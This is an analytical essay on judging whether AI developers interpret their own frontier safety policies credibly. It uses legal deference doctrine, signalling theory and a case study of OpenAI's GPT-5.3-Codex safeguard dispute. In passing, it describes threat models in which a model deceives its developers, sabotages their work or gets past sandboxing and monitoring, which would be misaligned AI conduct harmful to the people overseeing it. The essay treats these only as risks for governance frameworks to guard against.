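# Judging whether AI developers read their own safety policies credibly

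## What does a developer interpret when it reads its own safety policy?

A safety framework sets out how an AI developer will decide whether one of its models is too dangerous to train or release without added protection. It covers catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve developers have published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon among them. The three oldest frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

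When a model comes close to a limit in a developer's safety policy, the developer itself usually decides what the policy requires. A developer's statement of what its own policy requires or covers is a self-interpretation, and people outside the company have to decide how far to trust it.

Anyone judging a developer's interpretation also has to know which version of the policy the developer is reading, because the policies change often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts nine labelled versions from Anthropic, five from xAI and four from Google DeepMind. Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind each keep a public list of their versions. The table gives the versions in force in the summer of 2026.

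| Developer | Framework | First version | Version in force, summer 2026 | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Four, each with its own description |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels in three categories |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Tracked" and "Critical" Capability Levels across four risk domains |

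OpenAI's entry is the most likely to go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy, though it was still applying version 2 on 1 September.

California now requires large developers to publish a framework and justify any material change. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to maintaining one and giving regulators each update.

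OpenAI meets those duties with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it came out in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic also handles legal compliance separately, and writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words and adopts no statutory definition. So it helps to check which document a company means when it says it has followed its framework.

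### From threshold to decision

A threshold is a level of model capability at which the framework requires the developer to take a specified action. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, for example, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One way a model can reach the Critical level is by being able to use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

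Nobody can directly observe that a model has reached such a level, so OpenAI runs evaluations. It starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached the level. If the company wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts or an assessment by outside evaluators. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which the company uses to make a determination of whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI writes that the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a test score alone does not settle it.

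If the finding is yes, the framework requires safeguards, which are protections against misuse, theft of the model, or misbehavior by the model itself. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. A second report covers how well the safeguards work and how much risk is left, and then the company decides whether to go ahead.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence in 2026 with a model named Astra. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. This followed OpenAI's practice, described in FGF, the regulatory document, of treating models as over a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had imposed its strictest security rules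 on Astra work and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Astra raised two questions that more evaluations would not answer, because they are about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For Critical cyber capability, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused while it moved them to more secure systems, and said that some training and evaluations already met the new requirements. The first question is whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt, or whether it takes a firm finding. The second is whether a company has "specified" its security requirements if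 it sets them out in a blog post, or whether they had to go into the framework, which OpenAI had said it expected to update before any model reached Critical capability.

Google DeepMind adds an early warning to the same basic design. It defines "alert thresholds" that a model should trigger before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. When a model triggers one, the company assesses how close the model is to that level. If it judges the model still distant and the risk acceptable, its response may include changing the alert threshold. That can be reasonable when an alert comes too early, but it also means that the company assessing the alert can change what triggers the next one.

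Anthropic's third-generation policy specifies less in advance than either. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For each threshold, it recommends a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. Earlier versions listed specific controls for future models, which Anthropic now considers too rigid. The more flexible approach makes the outcome depend more on what someone at the company thinks "strong" means.

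### Four things a developer can do with one clause

Suppose a company's framework contains this sentence: "We will not release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards." The company has a new model and wants to offer it to 200 pharmaceutical firms.

A developer can interpret the wording of its policy, such as whether a sale to 200 vetted customers counts as a "release" or whether someone with a biology degree counts as a "novice". The answers do not depend on the model.

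A developer can judge whether its model meets a description in its safety policy, such as giving novices "substantial" help with a dangerous task. Suppose it gives forty novices the model and forty others a search engine, then compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task. The gap between the groups measures how much more the model helps than the search engine does. Whether that gap is "substantial" depends partly on what the word means, so the developer may still have to interpret the policy even if the experiment is well run.

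The developer can revise the policy by replacing "novices" with "people with no scientific training". Or it can depart from the policy by leaving the wording unchanged and selling the model, even though it accepts that the model fits the description and that the testers broke through the safeguards.

A reading, a determination, a revision or a departure could each lead to the model's release to customers on the same day, which is one reason people confuse them. But they call for different objections. An outsider can dispute a reading by citing the policy's text, and a determination by citing data. After a revision, the outsider can compare the two versions, and a departure is open to the objection that the company broke a promise. These differences give a company some incentive to describe a revision as a clarification, or a departure as a reading.

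Real cases tend to combine departures from a policy, revisions of it and interpretations of it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported a few shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, which was a tiny departure. The new version of the policy revised the interval to six months, and Anthropic added that the old definition of the interval had been ambiguous, which is a claim about interpretation. The review also reported that Anthropic had replaced the autonomy tasks that its policy named as placeholders. Anthropic conceded that the old text could be read as requiring a policy update first, and whether the replacement broke the policy depends on that reading. Anthropic judged the danger from all the shortfalls to be minimal.

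A developer's determination about a threshold can look more clear-cut than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Despite its finding, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

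Anthropic later clarified its research-automation threshold by revising the text. Under the current version, one way a model can cross the threshold is if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Anthropic gives the example that if progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. A reader of version 3.0 could have taken the wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is different and probably easier to reach, but version 3.1 ruled out that reading.

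A harder case then came up in discussion. Imagine that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since ninefold growth is two threefold gains in a year (3 × 3 = 9), yet the field is moving no faster than before. In its changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says this kind of case would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI speeds up the making of better AI and the process accelerates. Since the words changed, this counts as a revision. But Anthropic justifies the change by what the threshold was for, so an outsider still has to ask whether the new words express the purpose of the old ones or narrow it.

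### Who writes, tests, reads and decides

The work of writing, applying and reviewing a safety framework mostly happens inside one company. With a statute, by contrast, one body usually writes the rule and a court can overrule the people who apply it.

At OpenAI the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. It is responsible for approving the threat models behind the thresholds, reviewing the Capabilities Report and assessing whether the safeguards are enough. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes "the final determination", one of the document's clearest grants of interpretive power. The group can only make recommendations about release. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's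 members and chair. The group likewise recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The board may reverse leadership's decisions.

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes updates to the policy, approves decisions on training and release, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. The officer and the CEO together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. There are some checks on this role. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance. Complaints about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member. Roughly once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed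 its main procedures, but not whether its substantive judgments were right.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall but its new governance section as thin, with continued reliance on internal judgment and limited external accountability.

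Developers have practical reasons to interpret their own safety policies. The staff who built the tests know what the scores mean, and a company can hardly stop for outside arbitration whenever a word is unclear. But the employee interpreting a clause will often have colleagues waiting to release the model, which may encourage a lenient reading.

### Three meanings of "credible"

A critic who calls a developer's reading "not credible" could mean that the developer does not believe it, that the policy's wording does not support it, or that acting on it would leave the risk too high.

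In the example of the 200 pharmaceutical firms, the developer's staff may sincerely think that "release" means a public launch, because all their colleagues use the word that way. If the same framework elsewhere mentions "release to selected customers", their reading is poor even though it is sincere. Conversely, executives who would have argued for any reading that allowed the sale may happen to choose the one the text best supports, and their motive does not make that reading wrong.

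Even the best reading of a policy doesn't guarantee safety, because the policy's wording may be too weak. A model that barely helps novices but greatly helps trained virologists falls outside the invented clause on any fair reading, yet releasing it could be a disaster. Actual frameworks openly allow for similar outcomes. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, since its own release would then probably add little risk. It could apply that provision faithfully and still release a model when the total risk is high. Anthropic publishes recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. An outsider could therefore agree completely with Anthropic's reading of its policy and still think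 the risk unacceptable.

A doubtful reading of a policy may sometimes be the safer one. Anthropic believes the autonomy tests it substituted in 2024 gave a stronger assessment than the tests its policy named. If so, the substitution improved safety whether or not the policy's text allowed it.

The wording is the easiest of the three to check from outside, because outsiders need little more than the current framework and its earlier versions. Judging the risk requires technical evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Sincerity is even harder to judge. Without internal records, outsiders have to infer it from the company's conduct, such as when it first put the reading forward and whether it has ever stuck to a reading that went against its interests.

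## Why defer to an author's reading of its own rules, and why not?

US courts have long had to judge how organizations interpret their own rules. Congress gives a government agency, such as the Department of Labor, the power to write regulations. The agency applies them, and when someone sues over an unclear word, it tells the court what the word means, and judges decide how much weight to give its answer. Lawyers call it "deference" when a judge accepts such an answer because of who gave it.

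The argument for deference is that a rule's author knows what the rule was for, understands the technical subject, has evidence that others lack, and must apply the rule to events nobody foresaw. The argument against is that the author may profit from a lenient reading and can write vague rules to keep its options open. Both arguments apply to an AI developer reading its own safety framework, but some of their premises are much stronger than others.

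### Skidmore, Auer and Kisor

In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), seven workers at a meatpacking plant in Fort Worth, Texas, sued for overtime. Besides working days, they spent about half the nights of each week in or near the company's fire hall, where they could sleep or play pool as long as they stayed ready to answer an alarm. The official who administered the federal wage law thought the time on call counted as work, except for the hours spent sleeping and eating. The Supreme Court held that judges did not have to follow this opinion but could look to it for guidance. Its "power to persuade" would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, whether the reasoning was valid, and whether the opinion matched what the official said earlier and later.

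The official in Skidmore was an expert interpreting a wage law that Congress had written. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court considered the Labor Department's reading of its own regulations. Those regulations denied overtime to certain salaried staff unless their pay was "subject to" reduction for the quality or quantity of their work. A group of St. Louis police officers claimed overtime under this exception. Their manual listed 58 offenses, some punishable by docked pay, but they could prove only one case of a sergeant losing pay, in unusual circumstances. The Secretary of Labor said pay was "subject to" reduction only if the employer actually docked it or had a policy that made docking significantly likely. The Court accepted this reading because an agency's interpretation of its own regulation controls unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

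The Secretary of Labor set out this reading in a legal brief, but the Labor Department was not a party to the case and gave its view only because the Court asked for it. There was therefore less reason to suspect an excuse made up for the occasion. An AI developer explaining why its framework permits a release usually has a more direct stake in the answer.

The Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) involved an agency with more at stake. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist found no post-traumatic stress disorder. When he applied again in 2006, the department agreed that he had the disorder but paid him only from that year. Its regulation allowed back pay if it found "relevant" service records that it had overlooked, and Kisor had produced two, showing that he had fought in a particular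 operation. The department's appeals board decided that they were not relevant, because the original refusal was based on the lack of a diagnosis and nobody had disputed that he fought. A federal appeals court thought both sides' readings of "relevant" were reasonable and deferred to the department.

The Supreme Court sent the case back. It kept Auer deference, but the majority said that a judge must first work through the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, and may consider deferring only if more than one reasonable meaning remains. The agency's reading must be one of those meanings. It must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect "fair and considered judgment", which rules out after-the-fact excuses and convenient positions adopted for a lawsuit. Nor should judges defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on an older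 understanding. A reading that fails these conditions may still persuade a judge on its merits, as in Skidmore.

Judges have applied these conditions unevenly. Hammond and Walker (2025), in *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*, reviewed nearly 1,000 decisions that cite Kisor. Courts discussed whether the regulation was ambiguous in 88.4% of cases, but considered each of the last three conditions in only about one in five. Even when they deferred, they addressed every required step only 42.1% of the time. Agencies won 84.4% of cases where the court found the regulation ambiguous and 51.7% where it found the meaning clear. The two groups of cases may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the finding of ambiguity matters a good deal to the outcome. Outsiders judging an AI company could easily make the same mistake and stop checking once they agree that a clause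 is unclear.

### Where the law stands now

In 2024, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to accept agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. It did not overrule *Auer*, which concerns regulations. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed by a business lobby that wants less deference, argues that *Auer* cannot survive the same reasoning. The brief would keep the *Skidmore* approach, because a judge who gives an agency's opinion some respect still decides the question independently.

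The Chamber filed that brief in a case about another author interpreting its own rules. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine". The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, says in its commentary that this means more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17, and he argued that 17 is an ordinary size.

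The question in *Beaird v. United States* (2025), according to the Supreme Court's docket, is whether a 1993 decision, *Stinson*, still states the right rule for deferring to the commentary. The federal government sided with Beaird in asking the Court to set aside the judgment against him, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend *Stinson*. The Court heard argument on 13 October 2026 and had not ruled by the start of December. According to *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a legal commentary in Balls & Strikes, Justice Neil Gorsuch pressed for less deference and most of his colleagues seemed unconvinced. Justice Samuel Alito doubted that judges could decide what counts as "large" without relying at least partly on the commission. Chief Justice John Roberts questioned whether *Loper Bright* was relevant, since the commission belongs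 to the judicial branch and its guidelines are only advice. A ruling on those grounds might leave *Auer* unchanged.

Skidmore looks secure either way. Jacobi and Mickel describe it as central to how courts now review agencies' readings of statutes, and in their data from the seven months after Loper Bright, the outcomes considerably favored the agencies. So removing a duty to defer doesn't necessarily mean that agencies will usually lose. Skidmore is also the closer model for judging AI developers, because nobody outside a company has a duty to accept what it says about its framework.

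### What the author knows

In a part of the Kisor opinion that only four of the nine justices joined, Justice Elena Kagan wrote: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." She compared this to asking a colleague what an email meant. But she conceded that the argument is weaker if the drafters never thought about the issue, and also if a lot of time has passed, especially if the agency once read the rule differently.

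Those concessions matter a great deal for AI developers. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified suitable safeguards. If the drafters discussed whether the halt applies when OpenAI "cannot rule out" that capability, OpenAI presumably has notes or drafts from the time, and it could publish them as good evidence of what they intended. If they never discussed it, OpenAI has no original intention to report. It can still usefully explain what the clause was for, but outsiders can often work that out from the document too.

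A framework is a statement to the public, so even a well-documented intention is poor evidence of what the company promised if no ordinary reader would have taken that meaning from the words.

The argument from technical knowledge is better, but only for technical questions. Kagan gives the example of a drug regulation that depends on whether joining a molecule to lysine in a certain way creates a new "active moiety", and remarks that a judge probably has no idea. The Kisor majority saw little reason to defer on a common property-law term or an award of attorney's fees, because judges need less help with those. Similarly, OpenAI's security staff know far more than outsiders about whether a set of controls would stop someone stealing a model, but that expertise doesn't help them decide whether a blog post is enough to "specify" those controls. In general, a developer's expertise should count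 for more when the developer assesses a model than when it interprets an ordinary word in its framework.

A developer also has evidence that it can't safely publish, such as the exact steps a model gave to help someone build a weapon. This is a reason to give its judgment some weight. But outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence is dangerous or merely embarrassing. A developer can reduce this problem by showing the material to a few vetted people who don't work for it.

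Rules also have to be applied to cases their drafters did not foresee. US airport rules limit liquids and gels in hand luggage to small containers, and Kagan asks whether a jar of truffle pâté counts. No drafter could list every food, so someone has to decide what the rule is meant to prevent and whether pâté poses that danger. AI developers face more of these questions, and stranger ones. But an unforeseen case can justify changing a rule as easily as reinterpreting it. An agency generally has to invite public comment before amending a regulation, which takes time, whereas a developer can publish a new version of its framework whenever its leaders approve. A developer therefore has less need than an agency to handle unforeseen cases through interpretation, except when a decision cannot wait for a new version.

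Herz, in *Dilution of Auer Deference*, lists a more cynical argument among the possible justifications for deference: an agency that stretches its regulation could simply rewrite it, so a court that rejects the stretch only makes the agency take longer to reach the same result. An AI developer can revise its policy quickly, but it is still worth insisting on a revision, because a revision leaves a public record and may need the board's approval or a stated justification. A strained reading can have the same effect while avoiding all of this.

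### What the author gains

The objection from self-interest applies more strongly to companies than to most agencies. The Labor Department earned nothing when the police officers lost their claim to overtime. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept money in its budget by refusing Kisor back pay, but the officials who decided his case received none of it. Executives at an AI company may own shares whose value depends on the next release.

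Still, a motive only matters where the possible readings allow different things. If a company would release the same model on the same day under either reading, it gains little by choosing the lenient one. Self-interest can also favor strictness, because a developer caught stretching its own policy may lose the trust of customers, regulators and its own safety staff. This risk deters a company more when it thinks somebody is likely to check.

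The worry about vague drafting is most closely associated with the law professor John Manning, who set it out in a 1996 article. If courts accept an agency's readings of its own regulations, the agency can publish vague ones, confident that it can later impose the meaning it prefers. A body has a reason to write clear rules when it knows that someone else will interpret them, and deference removes that reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Auer opinion, later cited Manning in calling for the Court to reconsider that decision.

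In Kisor, Kagan and three other justices answered that there was "scarcely an anecdote" to support the theory. They quoted two scholars who knew of no regulation that anyone had made vague because of Auer. One of them had reviewed thousands of rules in government. The plurality also listed reasons for regulators to write clearly. Regulators want people to comply, which is easier if the rule is clear. Businesses push for precision so that they know what they may do. A vague rule is more likely to lose in court, and a later administration with different views can reinterpret it.

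Most of these pressures to be precise are weaker on an AI developer. The company that writes the framework also has to obey it, so no separate regulated business is asking for precision. Courts do not routinely rule on what a framework means. A new chief executive might interpret it differently, but companies have no regular elections that could hand control to an opposing party. One pressure remains, because a company's engineers need to know when they have to stop. But a precise promise also makes a later breach easier to spot, which gives the company a reason to be vague.

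So Manning's theory fits developers better than it fits agencies, though this is an argument about incentives and doesn't prove that any developer has written vaguely on purpose. Flexible wording can have a respectable motive, such as Anthropic's wish to avoid rigid rules. An outsider doesn't need to settle the motive, because a vague clause leaves the developer the same freedom whether it came from strategy or from honest uncertainty about the science.

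Unlike Auer, the contract law rule *contra proferentem* works against the drafter. If a term has two reasonable meanings, and nothing else settles which one the parties intended, a court may choose the meaning that is worse for the party that wrote it. That party could have made the term clear, so it bears the risk of the ambiguity. Courts often use the rule against insurers, whose customers sign a standard form they had no part in writing.

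The officers in Auer made a similar argument. They said that because courts were supposed to read exemptions from the wage law narrowly against employers, the Secretary should too. Scalia replied that this would make little sense, because the Secretary was free to write the regulation as broadly as he wished, within the limits of the statute. An AI developer could say the same about its framework. But a developer that wanted a weaker commitment would have had to publish weaker wording and be judged on it, so it should not get credit for strict wording and then be allowed to read it loosely.

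That makes the rule against the drafter a sensible tie-breaker when the other evidence is evenly balanced. It would be too harsh as a first resort, because a careful company would promise less if outsiders always chose the strictest meaning a sentence could bear.

### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Courts give Auer deference because they presume that when Congress gives an agency the power to write rules, it probably wants the agency to settle their ambiguities too. No legislature made a similar choice for OpenAI, which gave its own committee the job of interpreting the Preparedness Framework. Agencies also answer to a president, who answers to voters, while a developer's chief executive answers to a board and to investors. Under the Kisor majority opinion, judges decide whether the conditions for deference are met. At a developer, the people who make the equivalent decision are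 usually colleagues of the people who proposed the reading.

The contract analogy is also imperfect. Legislators, employees and business customers may have relied on the promises in these frameworks, but nobody negotiated the frameworks with the developers or paid for the promises as a customer pays an insurer.

An outsider can still borrow the questions that judges ask. The invented company with 200 pharmaceutical firms as customers announces the sale without the outside testing that its framework requires before a release. The same day, it explains that "release" means a launch to the general public. Following Kisor, an outsider would first look for other uses of the word in the framework and its earlier versions. This step matters in a real dispute over an autonomy clause in OpenAI's framework. If the meaning stays open, the outsider would check whether the explanation came from the officer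 responsible for the policy or from an employee's social media post. The company's knowledge of virology doesn't help it define "release". The timing also counts against the company, because it published this reading on the day it needed it. The case for deferring would be weaker still if, the year before, the company had called a trial with fifty hospitals a "release" and had put its safeguards through outside testing first.

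On those facts a court would probably refuse to defer. It would then interpret the clause for itself, and might still agree with the company.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose the company adds that it reached its reading after "careful and principled deliberation". A company that had barely deliberated could write the same thing. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct effect on the sender and commits the sender to nothing. Such a message can still carry some information when the two sides want similar things, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it becomes less informative as their interests move apart. An AI developer and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the company's assurances carry some information. They are least informative on whether to delay a profitable release, because that is where interests differ most.

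A costly signal is harder to fake. In 1973 Michael Spence described employers who cannot see which applicants are able. They can use a degree to identify the able ones, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able applicants find it easier to earn than the others do. If everyone found the degree equally hard, employers could not use it to tell applicants apart, however hard it was.

Expense alone doesn't show that a developer is reading its policy honestly, because a million-dollar report costs an honest company as much as a self-serving one. Letting an auditor read the internal emails about "release" is better evidence, because it harms the developer far more if the emails contradict its public explanation than if they match it. Delaying a model because of a strict reading of its own policy may also be a credible signal, but only if a self-serving developer would have been less willing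 to wait.

### How much should a signal change an outsider's mind?

We call a reading honest if the developer would have reached it with nothing at stake, and self-serving if the developer chose it because of what it allowed. A signal is evidence of honesty only if honest readings are more likely than self-serving ones to show it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An outsider starts out thinking that a reading is equally likely to be honest or self-serving. The outsider then learns that the developer published it six months before it had any model the reading would affect. Suppose that 60% of honest readings come with an early statement like this, and 20% of self-serving ones do. Out of 100 honest and 100 self-serving readings, 60 honest ones and 20 self-serving ones would have the signal. That makes 80 in total, of which 60 are honest, so the probability of honesty rises from 50%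 to 75%. As a formula:

P(honest | signal) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

The calculation is quicker with odds. Even odds are 1 to 1. The signal is three times as common among honest readings (60 / 20 = 3), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A more suspicious outsider who began at one chance in five would have starting odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43%. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same evidence and end up on opposite sides of 50% because their starting odds differed.

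If 60% of self-serving readings had the signal too, the ratio would be 1 and the outsider should not change their view at all. The phrase about careful deliberation has this problem, because companies with self-serving readings use it as well as honest ones.

The absence of a signal can also be evidence. In the example, 40% of honest readings and 80% of self-serving ones lack an early statement, so finding none lowers the probability of honesty from 50% to 33%. If the signal were rarer, appearing in 6% of honest readings and 2% of self-serving ones, finding it would still raise the probability to 75%, but not finding it would barely change the probability, because nearly every reading would lack it.

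Nobody has a large collection of developers' readings sorted into honest and self-serving, so an outsider has to guess these percentages and should try several. If self-serving companies send the signal 40% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that a company sending it is honest falls from 75% to 60%. The percentages can also change. Once companies learn that outsiders reward early statements, self-serving ones will publish more of them, perhaps preparing several possible readings to choose from later, and the signal will become less informative. This will probably happen fastest to signals that are easy to copy.

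An outsider can ask the same question about five kinds of evidence: how well the reading fits the text and its earlier versions, when the developer first stated it, how much of its reasoning the developer shows, whether anyone independent had a say, and what the developer gave up by adopting it. Working out a ratio for each and multiplying them together could overstate the evidence. Starting from even odds, two signals with a ratio of 3 would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and five would give 243 to 1, or more than 99%.

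That multiplication is valid only if having one signal makes another no more likely, both among honest readings and among self-serving ones. Signals often have a common cause. Suppose a company publishes a detailed explanation of its reading along with a favorable letter from an outside expert, and that each, as before, appears with 60% of honest readings and 20% of self-serving ones. But the same policy team arranged both, and a team that arranges one usually arranges the other. Among readings with a detailed explanation, 90% of the honest ones and 80% of the self-serving ones also have a letter.

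Both signals then appear together in 54% of honest cases (0.6 × 0.9) and 16% of self-serving ones (0.2 × 0.8). The combined ratio is about 3.4, which gives a probability of 77%. The outsider was already at 75% from the explanation alone, so the letter adds only two percentage points. Multiplying the two signals' separate ratios would have added fifteen. The letter would have added more if the company had played no part in choosing the expert and the expert had been free to publish a critical letter.

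## Was the wording really ambiguous?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI's own staff use a model at that level on a large scale, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, which are protections in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages their work or escapes their control.

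OpenAI had not put safeguards of that standard in place. It said it didn't need to, because the framework required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and OpenAI believed this one couldn't. Critics answered that the framework has no such condition.

In its defense, OpenAI read the safeguards as depending on autonomy and determined that the model lacked it. The defense fails if either the reading or the determination is wrong.

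### The clause

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a table that lists each threshold with its associated danger and safeguards. Here is the row for High cyber capability, with most of the wording shortened.

| Capability threshold | Associated risk of severe harm | Risk-specific safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks or the search for useful vulnerabilities | Attackers could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk | High-standard security controls; High-standard safeguards against misuse, for external deployment; "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as set out in Appendix C.2,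 for "large-scale internal deployment"; work on better cyberdefense |

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the middle column, where OpenAI describes the danger. The right-hand column, where OpenAI lists what it will do, doesn't mention autonomy.

In a later table, OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that is enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. If the attack involves tricking people, the model must be able to do that too. OpenAI classes this ability as a "Research Category", an area it studies but does not yet consider ready for a formal threshold.

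### What the two sides said

OpenAI raised the problem itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It wrote in a note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers might think that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the safeguards, however little autonomy the model had. OpenAI said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

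The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Midas said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

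Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework and that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which test something related to the ability in question. The spokesperson also said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

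The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed with Calvin that the clause was unambiguous. He also pointed out that the criticism has the awkward side effect of punishing OpenAI for making a good commitment and being honest about not having met it. That is a fair point, since outsiders would have found the gap much harder to spot if OpenAI had left the note out.

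### Testing both readings against the whole document

The strict reading, which Midas and Calvin favor, requires misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model in large-scale internal use, while OpenAI's reading requires them only for those with long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument starts from the table's headings. The right-hand column lists "risk-specific" guidelines, so each safeguard presumably addresses a danger in the middle column. Safeguards against misuse address attackers with better tools, while safeguards against misalignment address a model getting past sandboxing (confinement to a closed-off environment) or monitoring. OpenAI describes this second danger only in combination with autonomy, so if a model can't act alone for long, the misalignment safeguards may have nothing to prevent. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying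 plausible ways for a harm to happen in a given deployment, which is consistent with this reading.

The strict reading follows the grammar more closely. The disputed bullet begins with "Require" and is limited to large-scale internal deployment, just as the misuse bullet is limited to external deployment. If the drafters had wanted autonomy to be a further limit, they could have added it there.

Appendix C.2, which the bullet cites, is better evidence for the strict reading. There OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and says that one or more of them must cover every plausible route to the harm. It might claim, for instance, that the model has sound values, or that people and other AI systems reliably catch its bad actions. Another claim is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI suggests supporting with a long-range autonomy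 evaluation showing that the model can't act alone.

The appendix lists a model's lack of long-range autonomy as a way of meeting its standard. This makes sense on the strict reading, because every High cyber model needs an argument for its safety, and a model that can't act alone has an easy one. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy would never have to meet the standard, so there would be little reason to include this option.

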